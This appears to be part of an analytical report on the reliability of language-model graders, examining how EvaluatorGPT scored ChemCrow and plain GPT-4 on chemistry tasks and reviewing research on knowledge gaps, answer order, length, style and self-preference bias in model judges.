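The DEET task is one of several where plain GPT-4 deserved the higher mark. Another is the question about the boiling point of the product of isoamyl acetate and ethanol. With an acid catalyst, these compounds exchange parts to form two products, ethyl acetate and isoamyl alcohol. The reaction software returned only isoamyl alcohol, so ChemCrow looked up that compound and answered 130°C.

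Plain GPT-4 explained that the reaction needs a catalyst, named both products and gave their boiling points, about 77°C and 131°C. This answer is more complete, and it also corrects the question's assumption that there is a single product. The marks of 7 and 9 were reasonable. EvaluatorGPT's explanation was less careful, since it said isoamyl alcohol does not form under normal conditions but did not mention that plain GPT-4 had also named it as a product.

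The aspirin task has the widest gap in the table, 6 against 9, and EvaluatorGPT again favoured the better answer. Plain GPT-4 gave the usual reaction of salicylic acid with acetic anhydride. ChemCrow proposed oxidising an unusual aldehyde with a toxic chromium reagent, and its instructions included a note that one step contained an error and the user should consult a chemist. Hardly any chemist would choose this oxidation, but it could produce aspirin, so EvaluatorGPT went a little far in calling the method incorrect.

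EvaluatorGPT correctly noted that ChemCrow's paracetamol answer priced only one ingredient and gave little safety information. The lack of safety information was serious because the route used boron tribromide, which reacts violently with water, and ChemCrow gave no specific warning about it. Plain GPT-4 described the standard route and its hazards but left out the prices and suppliers the user had requested.

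These tasks concern very familiar compounds or a reaction whose weaknesses plain GPT-4 had described. EvaluatorGPT could recognise better chemistry in such cases, so its errors elsewhere do not mean that it ignored the chemistry altogether.

### Tasks where both answers were weak

In the carbon dioxide task, the user asked for a new organocatalyst, an organic molecule that speeds up a reaction without a metal. ChemCrow started from phenol, which its literature search had described as useful when combined with organic bases. It then used a tool to modify phenol and proposed the result, `C=C1CC1COc1ccccc1`, because a patent check reported it as new.

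The modification replaced the hydrogen on phenol's oxygen, and that hydrogen is probably what helps phenol act as a catalyst. ChemCrow gave no reason to expect the new molecule to work. It also repeated a list of "organocatalysts" that included compounds of the metals zirconium and chromium.

Plain GPT-4 proposed a guanidine, a nitrogen-rich group that can bind carbon dioxide, together with a second group to stabilise the result. The idea is sensible, but it gave no structure, so there is no particular molecule to make or check for novelty. The other system supplied a molecule without a rationale.

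EvaluatorGPT identified both weaknesses in its comments but still gave plain GPT-4 a 9. Its written criticism is more useful here than its score, which alone would suggest that plain GPT-4 had nearly solved the problem.

Neither route to safinamide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, would work as written. ChemCrow chose two suitable ingredients but left out the reducing agent needed to finish the reaction, so the procedure would stop at an intermediate. EvaluatorGPT missed this and mostly repeated ChemCrow's warning that the robot could not carry out some actions.

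Plain GPT-4's printed route is much further from correct. Safinamide contains two benzene rings, but the route starts with one and never adds another. Its final product also has an alcohol where the drug has an amide. EvaluatorGPT called plain GPT-4's synthesis more complete and gave it 8 against ChemCrow's 6, although this is one of the notebooks where it may have graded an earlier version.

### Atorvastatin in both rounds

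EvaluatorGPT did sometimes score ChemCrow higher. In the April preprint, Bran and colleagues report that it gave ChemCrow a 9 and plain GPT-4 a 6 on atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. They judged plain GPT-4's plan wrong overall and inconsistent about which intermediate had been reached. EvaluatorGPT therefore gave the better answer the higher mark, but a 9 was generous because ChemCrow's route starts from a compound that needs only one protecting group removed to become atorvastatin. The reaction is valid, but the user would be buying a nearly finished drug and completing the last step.

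ChemCrow also made a mistake when the user asked whether making the drug would be cheaper than buying it. It compared the ingredients' total price, $91, with a price of $6 for atorvastatin and concluded that buying was cheaper. But the $6 bought only 1 mg, while the ingredients included 250 mg of the starting compound, enough for up to about 227 mg of the drug. At $6 per milligram, that much atorvastatin would cost more than $1,300, so on ChemCrow's own figures, making it was far cheaper.

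The later notebook contains essentially the same route, the same two key prices and the same wrong conclusion. This time EvaluatorGPT gave ChemCrow a 7 and plain GPT-4 an 8. It credited ChemCrow for comparing the costs but did not point out that the comparison was backwards.

Plain GPT-4's later route was no better than its April plan. It began with a bare pyrrole, a small ring of four carbons and a nitrogen, and never added most of the groups attached to this ring in atorvastatin. Its last step made an ester, while atorvastatin is an acid. EvaluatorGPT nevertheless generated praise for GPT-4's "strong understanding of the synthesis process".

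The quality of ChemCrow's chemistry barely changed between rounds, so it can't easily explain why ChemCrow went from a three-point lead to a one-point deficit. The wording of the task, plain GPT-4's answer and perhaps the grading prompt did change. Each answer got only one grade per round, so ordinary variation between runs could also explain part of the shift.

### Patterns in the marks and comments

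Plain GPT-4's lead in the notebooks was similar whichever system gave the sounder answer. It averaged 1.75 points on the four tasks where plain GPT-4's chemistry was better and 1.4 points on the six where ChemCrow's was. A grader that scored answers on their chemistry should have put ChemCrow ahead on most of those six. The groups are small and sorting the tasks involves judgement, but moving one or two tasks between groups would not reverse the result.

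Bran and colleagues attribute EvaluatorGPT's preference to its heavy reliance on confidence and fluency. The logs are consistent with that explanation. EvaluatorGPT also seems to have used each system's answer as the standard for criticizing the other's, since it had no reference answer.

The language-model judge criticized ChemCrow's DEET route for omitting the conversion of m-toluic acid, which was the first step in plain GPT-4's route but unnecessary in ChemCrow's. For Ricci's catalyst, it criticized the lack of protecting groups, which plain GPT-4 had used, and for atorvastatin, the lack of a discussion of legality, which plain GPT-4 had included. On the boiling-point task, its main criticism of ChemCrow closely followed the wording of plain GPT-4's answer.

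EvaluatorGPT also criticised plain GPT-4 for not using computational tools and not checking whether its carbon dioxide catalyst was new, both of which ChemCrow had done. But plain GPT-4's answers often contained more steps, explanations and cautions, so EvaluatorGPT could find more items missing from ChemCrow's. An unnecessary protecting step could then count twice, as a strength of plain GPT-4's answer and as a gap in ChemCrow's.

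Grading each answer separately would test this explanation. If EvaluatorGPT no longer called for protecting groups in the one-step route to Ricci's catalyst, which does not need them, the mistake probably came from plain GPT-4's answer; otherwise, EvaluatorGPT made it independently.

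## Graders that lack the knowledge to find the error

Bran and colleagues attribute EvaluatorGPT's preference for plain GPT-4 to its lack of knowledge. This explanation works only if EvaluatorGPT both rewards polished writing and misses errors. If it caught every impossible reaction, it would still rank most answers correctly despite favoring polish. If it missed every error but ignored style, it would have no reason to prefer either system.

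### A model of style and error detection

Suppose a grader marks two answers to the same task, one correct but plain and the other wrong but polished. The polished answer earns a style bonus of *s* points. The grader notices the error in the polished answer with probability *p*, wrongly faults the correct answer with probability *q*, and deducts *L* points in either case. Relative to a shared starting mark, the wrong answer scores *s* − *pL* on average and the correct one scores −*qL*. The wrong answer therefore has the higher average score when *s* > (*p* − *q*)*L*.

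With a deduction of 5 points and a bonus of 1, the ranking flips once *p* − *q* falls below 0.2.

| Grader | *p* | *q* | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds most errors | 0.6 | 0.1 | correct answer ahead by 1.5 |
| Finds some errors | 0.3 | 0.1 | tie |
| Finds few errors | 0.2 | 0.1 | wrong answer ahead by 0.5 |
| Finds most errors but also faults sound answers | 0.6 | 0.5 | wrong answer ahead by 0.5 |

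The grader in the last row finds as many errors as the one in the first row, but it also objects to half of the correct answers, so it ranks the wrong answer higher. EvaluatorGPT made this kind of objection when it called for protecting groups in a one-step synthesis that did not need them.

A grader can also score correct answers higher on average and still get many comparisons wrong. As long as the bonus is smaller than the deduction, the correct answer wins a comparison only if the grader finds the error and deducts nothing from the correct answer. The grader in the first row does both 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.9), assuming the two judgements are independent. The correct answer therefore loses almost half of the comparisons, even though it is 1.5 points ahead on average.

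The marks in the ChemCrow notebooks allow a rough estimate of the real values. Plain GPT-4 led by about 1.4 points where ChemCrow's chemistry was sounder and by 1.75 where plain GPT-4's was. If plain GPT-4 always received the style bonus, those leads equal *s* − (*p* − *q*)*L* and *s* + (*p* − *q*)*L*. Solving gives a bonus of about 1.6 points and a correctness effect of less than 0.2. With a deduction of 5 points, *p* − *q* would be about 0.03, far below what the grader needed. The estimate is imprecise because there were only ten tasks, and both answers contained errors on several of them, but the bonus is so much larger than the correctness effect that small changes in either number wouldn't affect the conclusion.

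### What the ChemCrow grades can't settle

A low value of *p* − *q* shows that EvaluatorGPT rarely acted on errors, but not why. GPT-4 both wrote plain GPT-4's answers and graded them, so the notebooks show which tasks it could solve. EvaluatorGPT preferred plain GPT-4's answer on every task, including the four where its chemistry was better and the six where it was worse. We would expect these results if the grader missed errors because it lacked the knowledge to find them, but a grader that always favored GPT-4's style would have produced the same results regardless of what it knew.

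Some of EvaluatorGPT's mistakes, such as overlooking ChemCrow's price check, had nothing to do with chemistry. *p* depends on both whether a grader knows enough to check an answer and whether it does check.

### Questions that the grader can and can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, separated knowledge from style more cleanly. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with unambiguous answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200. Human annotators marked each answer as correct or incorrect, with three annotations per answer, and the researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict.

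Five of the six models also served as graders. Since each grader had taken the test itself, the researchers could compare its grading on questions it had answered correctly with its grading on questions it had got wrong. They measured agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the pairwise test, one answer was always correct and the other incorrect, and the grader saw them in both orders. These are the results without a reference answer:

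| Grader | Pairwise, could answer | Pairwise, couldn't answer | Single answer, could answer | Single answer, couldn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

All five graders were worse at grading questions they couldn't answer themselves. If GPT-4o had declared no ties, its pairwise figures would correspond to choosing the correct answer about 89% of the time on questions it could answer and 65% on those it couldn't.

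When Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o a correct answer written by a person, its pairwise agreement on the questions it had failed rose from 0.30 to 0.83. The answers under comparison had not changed, so most of the difficulty must have come from not knowing the right answer, rather than from the questions being harder for anyone to grade. Giving GPT-4o its own wrong answers instead lowered agreement to 0.16.

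This is the best evidence for the knowledge explanation, although it comes from finance and mathematics. It also shows that knowledge isn't enough. When GPT-4o graded single answers to questions it could answer, its agreement with the annotators was only 0.46.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a smaller gap. The researchers separated cases in which a model could improve a flawed answer by itself from cases in which it needed a user's feedback. They then asked the same model to choose between an answer written with the feedback and one written without it. The model preferred the answer written with feedback 87.7% of the time in the first group and 72.2% in the second. The second rate is still well above chance, so a grader that can't produce a better answer can often recognise one.

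### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested graders with most of the style bonus removed. GPT-4o answered difficult questions several times, and the test kept the questions it answered both correctly and incorrectly. Each pair in the main test has one correct and one incorrect answer, both written by GPT-4o. The correct and incorrect answers also have almost the same average length, 562 and 561 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Of the 350 pairs, 154 come from college-level exam questions, and only 11 of those are about chemistry.

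GPT-4o chose the correct answer in 50.9% of the pairs when asked only to name the better one, and in 56.6% when told to answer the question itself first. Tan and colleagues compare these scores with 50% for guessing, which is a little harsh because they counted a choice only if GPT-4o made it again after they swapped the order of the answers. A grader that guessed at random each time would pass only 25% of the time. Still, GPT-4o failed to identify the correct answer in more than four pairs out of ten, even though the answers differed too little in style to mislead it much.

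The selection of questions put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, since every pair came from a question on which it was unreliable. A second set of pairs, built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, gives some idea of the effect. Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own, as expected if graders miss errors because they lack the relevant knowledge. But GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%), so part of Claude's drop is probably because its pairs were harder.

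Scores have risen a great deal since then. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 graders in March and April 2026 on JudgeBench and on the human votes from MT-Bench. Five of them show the range:

| Grader | Agreement with MT-Bench voters | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
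| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |

These figures leave out ties, which helps to explain why GPT-4o scores ten points higher here than in the original study. But under the same rules, the error rate is about a third for GPT-4o and about 4% for the best graders. The same five models differ by less than two points in their agreement with MT-Bench voters, so a developer who chose a grader by its agreement with people in chat could easily pick one that misses about a third of these errors.

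### When checking is easier than solving

A model can often check a solution to a problem it can't solve, though the knowledge explanation assumes it can't. For example, finding the factors of a large number is hard, but anyone with a calculator can check two proposed factors by multiplying them.

*SciEx* (2024) provides some evidence that grading can work this way. Language models were far from perfect at answering its scientific exams, yet GPT-4V's marks for whole exams correlated at 0.948 with those of human experts. But errors on individual questions can cancel when the marks for an exam are added up, and giving every exam the same bonus doesn't change the correlation. In the ChemCrow experiment, one system apparently received most of the bonus, so adding up the marks would not have removed it.

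Tan and colleagues tested the same models as solvers and graders and found them little better at grading overall. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%. The results varied more by type of problem, with GPT-4o much better at judging than solving in mathematics (75.0% against 58.9%) but worse in coding (59.5% against 73.8%). Presumably this is because a grader can see a false step in a written calculation, while a fault in a program may appear only when someone runs it.

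A grader can find some chemical errors with a limited check, as it would a false step in a calculation. Counting atoms is enough to find the leftover oxygen in plain GPT-4's route to Takemoto's catalyst. Comparing names with structures would have exposed the wrong product names in the hydrogen bromide task. These checks are easy only for a grader that can read the notation, and GPT-4 was bad at them in 2023 because it could not reliably turn a name into a structure.

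Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReTRACE*, show how common such errors are in more recent synthesis plans. ReTRACE is an agent that plans syntheses with chemistry software, and the researchers audited its routes with structural checks by a program followed by a review by a model grader. When ReTRACE ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 497 of its 1,250 routes failed. The researchers sorted each failed route by the most easily checked fault in it:

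| Fault | Share of failed routes |
|---|---|
| Carbon atoms appear or vanish without a reagent to account for them | 22.9% |
| The product has the wrong connections, position or ring size | 34.8% |
| The reagent can't bring about the change | 9.5% |
| No known mechanism leads to the product | 32.8% |

Only the faults in the first row can be found with little more than bookkeeping. To find a fault in the second row, a grader has to know what the reaction normally produces. The audit's counts include only detected faults, so the true share of harder faults may be larger.

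A reaction can pass all four of these tests and still fail in the laboratory, for example because a bulky group blocks the reacting atom or the catalyst doesn't suit the ingredients. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) tested whether language models can predict such failures. They took 640 reactions of eight types from their company's laboratory, and half of the reactions had worked. Each model received the ingredients, intended product and conditions, and had to predict whether the reaction had succeeded.

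The best models were right about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simple statistical model beat them on seven of the eight reaction types, although it had the advantage of training on the company's own data. In 95 pairs of reactions that differed only in the catalyst, no language model was significantly better than chance at picking the catalyst that had worked. More reasoning time did not clearly help. Wang and colleagues argue that reasoning alone generally cannot determine a reaction's outcome, so a grader gains little here from having a finished answer to check.

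These results can be used in the bonus model. When half of the reactions have worked, *p* − *q* equals twice the accuracy minus 1, which is 0.3 for a grader that is right 65% of the time. With a deduction of 5 points, a style bonus above 1.5 would put the wrong answer ahead, and EvaluatorGPT's estimated bonus was 1.6. At 50% accuracy, any bonus would be enough. Most models outside Anthropic's Claude family also overestimated how likely reactions were to work, so as graders they would tend to pass bad steps.

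### How much chemistry current models know

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) provides the main comparison between language models and human chemists. Its test, ChemBench, has 2,788 questions, and 19 chemists answered a subset of 236. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, got almost twice as many right as the best chemist. Most of the chemists who described their background were doctoral students, and the questions covered the whole field, so many questions must have fallen outside their specialties. Even so, given this result, a general lack of chemical knowledge is a poor explanation for newer graders' errors.

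The gaps were in particular skills, such as predicting how many signals a compound produces in nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique that distinguishes atoms by their surroundings. Atoms in equivalent positions share a signal, so the answer depends on the symmetry of the molecule. o1-preview was right only 22% of the time, though it had to work from SMILES strings while the chemists saw drawings.

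Mirza and colleagues also found that the models' accuracy did not depend on how complex a molecule was. They suggest that the models may rely on how closely a molecule resembles those in their training data instead of reasoning about its structure. That would fit EvaluatorGPT's record, which was better on aspirin than on Takemoto's catalyst.

A grader's poorly calibrated confidence may be as harmful as the gaps in its knowledge. The researchers asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. On questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4 rated its confidence 1 on the one question it got right and 4 on the six it got wrong. Seven questions are too few for a general estimate, but several other models were also poorly calibrated. A developer therefore can't safely accept a model's confident grades and send only the doubtful ones to a chemist.

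The models often did no better than chance at predicting which of two compounds chemists at a drug company would prefer to pursue. A grader of ChemCrow's molecular design tasks would have needed some of the same judgement.

Results from 2026 show quick progress on reading structures and slower progress on harder problems. Wang and colleagues asked models 800 questions about molecules written in SMILES, such as how much they weigh or how many rings they have. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 96% at its highest reasoning setting, and many models counted rings without a mistake. In *FrontierScience* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style science questions but 25% on research problems. Chemistry was the models' strongest subject in both sets. In *ChemDeduce* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol identified 67% of unknown chemicals by choosing simulated experiments and interpreting the results.

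### What the explanation predicts for today's graders

If missing knowledge caused EvaluatorGPT's errors, a current model should catch many of them. It should identify the leftover oxygen in the route to Takemoto's catalyst and the wrong names in the hydrogen bromide task, and rank ChemCrow higher on both. A researcher could test this cheaply by having a current model regrade the public notebooks with the original prompt, though the notebooks may be in its training data. If the model found the errors but still gave plain GPT-4 higher marks, the extra marks for style would be the more important cause.

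The audit of ReTRACE's routes is close to such a test. Xie and colleagues had a researcher trained in synthetic chemistry review 59 routes, and the audit reached the same verdict on 57. The two disagreements went in opposite directions, so there was no sign of general leniency. But there was only one reviewer, who was not blinded to the test conditions, and the routes covered only six targets. Software also did part of the audit, so the agreement does not reflect the model's judgment alone.

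Chemists tried two other ReTRACE plans in the laboratory and had to revise both. In one, they expected an unprotected acid group to take part in the wrong reaction. They also moved another step to the beginning because crowding around the reacting atoms would have lowered its yield. The general plan was sound, and both syntheses reached their targets after the changes. Problems like these depend on how well a reaction works, the area where Wang and colleagues found language models weakest.

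Better agents may be harder to grade. In one test set of 190 targets, ReTRACE's first-choice route passed the audit for 65.8% of targets with GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.9% with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. As agents stop losing atoms and drawing the wrong products, a larger share of their remaining errors will concern yields, side reactions and catalysts. A grader could then know more chemistry than EvaluatorGPT did and still have a low *p* for those errors.

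## Answer order, length, style and shared authorship

EvaluatorGPT gave plain GPT-4 the higher mark on all 13 ordinary tasks. If it had been guessing, the same system would have won all 13 in only about 1 of 4,000 such experiments. Lack of knowledge alone would not lead a grader to prefer either system, so something else must have favoured plain GPT-4 each time. The two systems' answers differed in several ways unrelated to chemistry.

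### Answer order

In every task notebook, ur-whitelab's code gives EvaluatorGPT both answers in a single call, with ChemCrow's first and plain GPT-4's second. Because this order never changes, EvaluatorGPT's marks can't show whether it prefers plain GPT-4's answers or whichever answer comes second. The chemists saw the answers in shuffled order.

Order can matter because what a language model has already written can influence what it writes next. EvaluatorGPT wrote Student 1's mark and criticisms before anything about Student 2. If it had just criticised ChemCrow for leaving something out, it could have rated an answer that included the item more highly than if it had graded that answer alone. Some models also favour answers in one position, regardless of their content.

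The usual check is a swap test, in which the grader sees each pair twice, once in each order. Suppose the grader would put plain GPT-4 ahead by *g* points on merit alone, and coming second adds *o* points to an answer's score. GPT-4's lead is then *g* + *o* when it comes second and *g* − *o* when it comes first. The average of the two leads is *g*, and half their difference is *o*.

The notebooks give results for only one answer order, in which plain GPT-4 leads by an average of 1.6 points. If it still led by 1.6 points after the answers were swapped, order would have had no effect. If ChemCrow led by 1.6 points instead, order would account for the whole result.

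Researchers report swap tests in two main ways. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is swapped. Position bias, as Norman and colleagues define it, is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to the first position. A grader that flips at random can have a high flip rate and no position bias. Only a bias towards the second position could have consistently helped plain GPT-4.

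Flip rates are still high in many small models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured inconsistent verdicts on 1,120 pairs and found rates of 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for Llama 3 8B. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight graders compared answers that contained advertising. Their flip rates averaged 31%, and the lowest was 24%.

Norman and colleagues found lower rates among 16 graders, with a median of 9% on chat questions and 17% on the harder pairs of JudgeBench. Position bias in their full set of 21 graders ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. GPT-4o's bias was 0.045 and GPT-5.4's was 0.083, so newer models are not always less biased.

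Repeating the same call would not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest bias but also the highest agreement with itself, 0.992, when it graded the same pairs again. EvaluatorGPT could likewise have given plain GPT-4 the higher mark in every repeat because of the position of GPT-4's answer.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict, even for one model. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested graders on pairs of summaries and counted how often the order affected the verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) recorded which position won most of a grader's repeated verdicts on each of 29 questions.

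| Source | Grader | Favoured position |
|---|---|---|
| *BayesJudge* | GPT-4o-mini | second, in 83% of 329 affected cases |
| *BayesJudge* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | second, in 87% of 908 affected cases |
| *BayesJudge* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | second in 48% and first in 27% of 142 affected cases |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | GPT-4o-mini | first, on 21 of 29 questions |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | GPT-4.1-mini | no clear preference (first on 17 of 29) |

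GPT-4o-mini favoured opposite positions in the two experiments. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a strong position bias on summaries but one of only 0.041 in the chat test by Norman and colleagues. A developer therefore has to run the swap test on the actual task and prompt. A figure for GPT-4 in chat would not show whether answer order affected EvaluatorGPT's grading of synthesis plans.

Order also matters most when two answers are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) asked graders to choose the text that students would find easier to understand, and compared their choices with teachers'. Most of the position bias occurred on pairs of texts that were close in difficulty, judging by the teachers' choices. A grader that can't recognize chemical errors may find a sound plan and an impossible one about equally good, so order would be more likely to affect its choice.

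One result in the ChemCrow experiment is evidence against a strong order effect. On the request that both systems refused, the first answer won by 8 to 7. The two refusals were similar, so a strong bias towards the second position should have been visible there, but one pair is far too little to rule the effect out.

DeShong and colleagues avoided order effects by having their graders score each answer in a separate prompt. This also prevented direct comparison of the answers, which can help a grader notice small differences.

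### Answer length

Plain GPT-4's printed answer is longer than ChemCrow's in 12 of the 13 ordinary notebooks. For Takemoto's catalyst, GPT-4 used about 270 words and ChemCrow about 80. The exception is the comparison of palladium catalysts, where both answers have about 170 to 180 words. The GPT-4 answer printed there may not be the one EvaluatorGPT graded.

A long answer gives a grader more to praise. A grader that looks for coverage, as EvaluatorGPT's instructions encouraged, may also give credit for each extra step or caution, whether or not the task needed it. Bran and colleagues list a preference for wordier answers among the weaknesses of model graders.

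A length-controlled comparison estimates which answer the grader would prefer if both were equally long. The researcher fits a statistical model to many verdicts, for example

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × *d*

where *P* is the probability that the grader prefers system B and *d* is how much longer B's answer is. The number *b* measures the effect of length. Setting *d* to zero leaves *a*, the preference that remains at equal length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) apply a method of this kind to chat models in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*.

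Suppose a grader prefers B in 70% of the pairs where B's answer is 100 words longer, and each extra 100 words adds 0.6 to the left side of the equation. The left side is 0.85 for those pairs. At equal length it would be 0.25, which corresponds to a preference for B of about 56%. Length would then account for more than half of B's advantage over an even split.

This method needs pairs in which B's answer is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter. The ChemCrow data has only 13 pairs, and the same system's answer is nearly always longer, so a fitted value of *b* would mean little. The individual marks suggest that length does not fully explain the score differences. Plain GPT-4's atorvastatin answer is more than three times as long as ChemCrow's but scored only one point higher. On the boiling-point task, the answers are about 150 and 130 words long, but plain GPT-4 led by two points.

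Evidence from 2026 is mixed on how much length affects graders' verdicts. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 graders, which means length explained at most about 0.01% of the variation in verdicts. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), by contrast, three of four graders had a length bias.

The two results can both be right. A simple correlation does not hold quality constant, so if the longer answers in a dataset were slightly worse, a preference for length and a preference for quality could cancel out. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* used a statistical analysis designed to separate the effects of the features that influence a grader. The graders and tasks also differed. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising, since they used a single grading prompt and switched off the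 models' reasoning. It would be unsafe to assume that current graders ignore the length of a synthesis plan.

### Style and confidence

Bran and colleagues put more weight on confidence and fluency, citing the marks for Takemoto's catalyst. The two answers on that task also differed in length, number of steps and chemistry, so the example can't show which difference earned the extra marks.

The safinamide task gives some support to the idea that confidence helped. ChemCrow seems to have lost marks with EvaluatorGPT for honestly warning about invalid steps. Plain GPT-4 printed a worse route with only a general note about optimising the conditions, and it does not seem to have lost marks for the error it left unmarked.

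The opposite happened with atorvastatin. Plain GPT-4 wrote that it could not give specific reaction conditions or guarantee that the synthesis would succeed, and later added that making the drug might be illegal. EvaluatorGPT still gave it the higher mark and praised the discussion of legality. EvaluatorGPT may have rewarded cautions that sounded responsible and penalised those that identified a specific fault, but two examples are too few to establish that.

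A proper test of style changes the wording and keeps the content fixed. Mahbub and Feng (2025) replaced words with synonyms and paraphrased answers to reading-comprehension questions to see whether graders would still favour their own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated this set-up, among others, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of a response affects how strongly graders favour their own text. These experiments concern graders' preference for their own answers in general tasks, so they provide little evidence of how many points a confident tone adds to a flawed synthesis plan.

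The summarising step in the ChemCrow experiment only partly controlled for style. The rewritten answers still contained short laboratory instructions and structure strings, while plain GPT-4's answers read more like a textbook.

### GPT-4 as a grader of GPT-4

Self-preference is a model grader's tendency to score its own text higher than the text deserves. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied it in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, using summaries of news articles. According to Roytburg and colleagues, the study found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more.

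Early tests could not easily separate bias from quality, because a strong model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker one may be right. Later researchers compared the grader's verdicts with an outside standard, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem.

Suppose a grader's own answer is better in 60% of comparisons, but the grader chooses it in 70%, an apparent bias of 10 percentage points. This could happen if the grader chooses its own answer in 90% of the comparisons where that answer is better and 40% of those where it is worse. It would then wrongly choose its own answer in 16% of all comparisons (40% of the 40%) and wrongly reject it in 6% (10% of the 60%), and the apparent bias is the difference between these two error rates.

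Roytburg and colleagues point out that even when a grader prefers its own worse answer, the cause may not be self-preference. The grader probably found the question hard, so it may also be unsure which answer is better. To test this, they replaced the grader's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and kept the competing answer the same. If the grader chose the replacement just as often, its original choice was not due to authorship.

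The table gives some of their results on open-ended chat questions. The middle column is the average probability that the grader chooses its own worse answer, and the last column is that probability minus the probability that it chooses another model's worse answer.

| Grader | Chose its own worse answer | Left after the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
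| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

Most of the apparent self-preference disappears for the smaller Qwen models, which were mostly guessing. The largest Qwen model chose its own worse answers least often, but more than half of what remained was a real preference for its own work. About half of the findings lost statistical significance in the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated. One limitation is that three other language models decided by majority vote which chat answers were better, and those models may share some of the graders' preferences.

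Other recent tests found little or no self-preference after similar corrections. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models graded their own and each other's selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw preference for its own selections, but nearly every other grader also rated them highly. After accounting for quality, the study found no significant self-preference overall, though the graders varied. In a small study of dental coaching, DeShong and colleagues compared each grader with a control grader and detected no preference for models from the grader's own family.

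Familiarity is another possible cause of self-preference. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. A model's own writing is usually easy for it to predict, so it could favour that writing without recognising it as its own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the quarter of answers that each grader could predict most easily. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was 1.48 on programming tasks, so familiarity did not explain the effect there. On medical questions the ratio was 1.03, which is almost no self-preference.

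Self-preference is a weaker explanation for the ChemCrow results than it first seems. GPT-4 wrote the final answers of both systems, so a simple preference by EvaluatorGPT for GPT-4's text should have helped both. The code also labelled the answers only as the work of Student 1 and Student 2.

The GPT-4 grader could still have favoured plain GPT-4's answers because they were more familiar. ChemCrow's answers contain structure strings, prices and laboratory procedures from its tools, which GPT-4 would probably predict less well than an explanation written from memory. Plain GPT-4's answers are also close to what the grader would have written, including the mistakes. If GPT-4 had wrongly learned that a synthesis needed protecting groups, it could include that error in its answer and then reward it when grading. The cause would be shared ignorance rather than a preference for its own work, so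 a grader from another company could make the same mistake if it had learned the same wrong chemistry.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Order, length, style and familiarity all favoured, or could have favoured, the same system, so the existing marks can't separate their effects. A new experiment on the same tasks could vary them one at a time.

Every pair should be judged in both orders. A model from a third company should rewrite both answers in one format, without tool names or phrases such as "As an expert chemist", and a chemist should check that the rewriting has not corrected or added any errors. Some difference in length would remain, because a six-step route needs more words than a one-step route.

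The third change is to plant a known error. Ricci's catalyst is a good place to start because both systems gave workable routes. ChemCrow's route uses an isothiocyanate, which supplies the catalyst's sulfur. Deleting "thio" leaves "isocyanate", a compound with oxygen in place of that sulfur, so the route makes the wrong molecule while the answer's length and style hardly change. Plain GPT-4's longer route makes the isothiocyanate itself, so the reagent for that step would have to change too.

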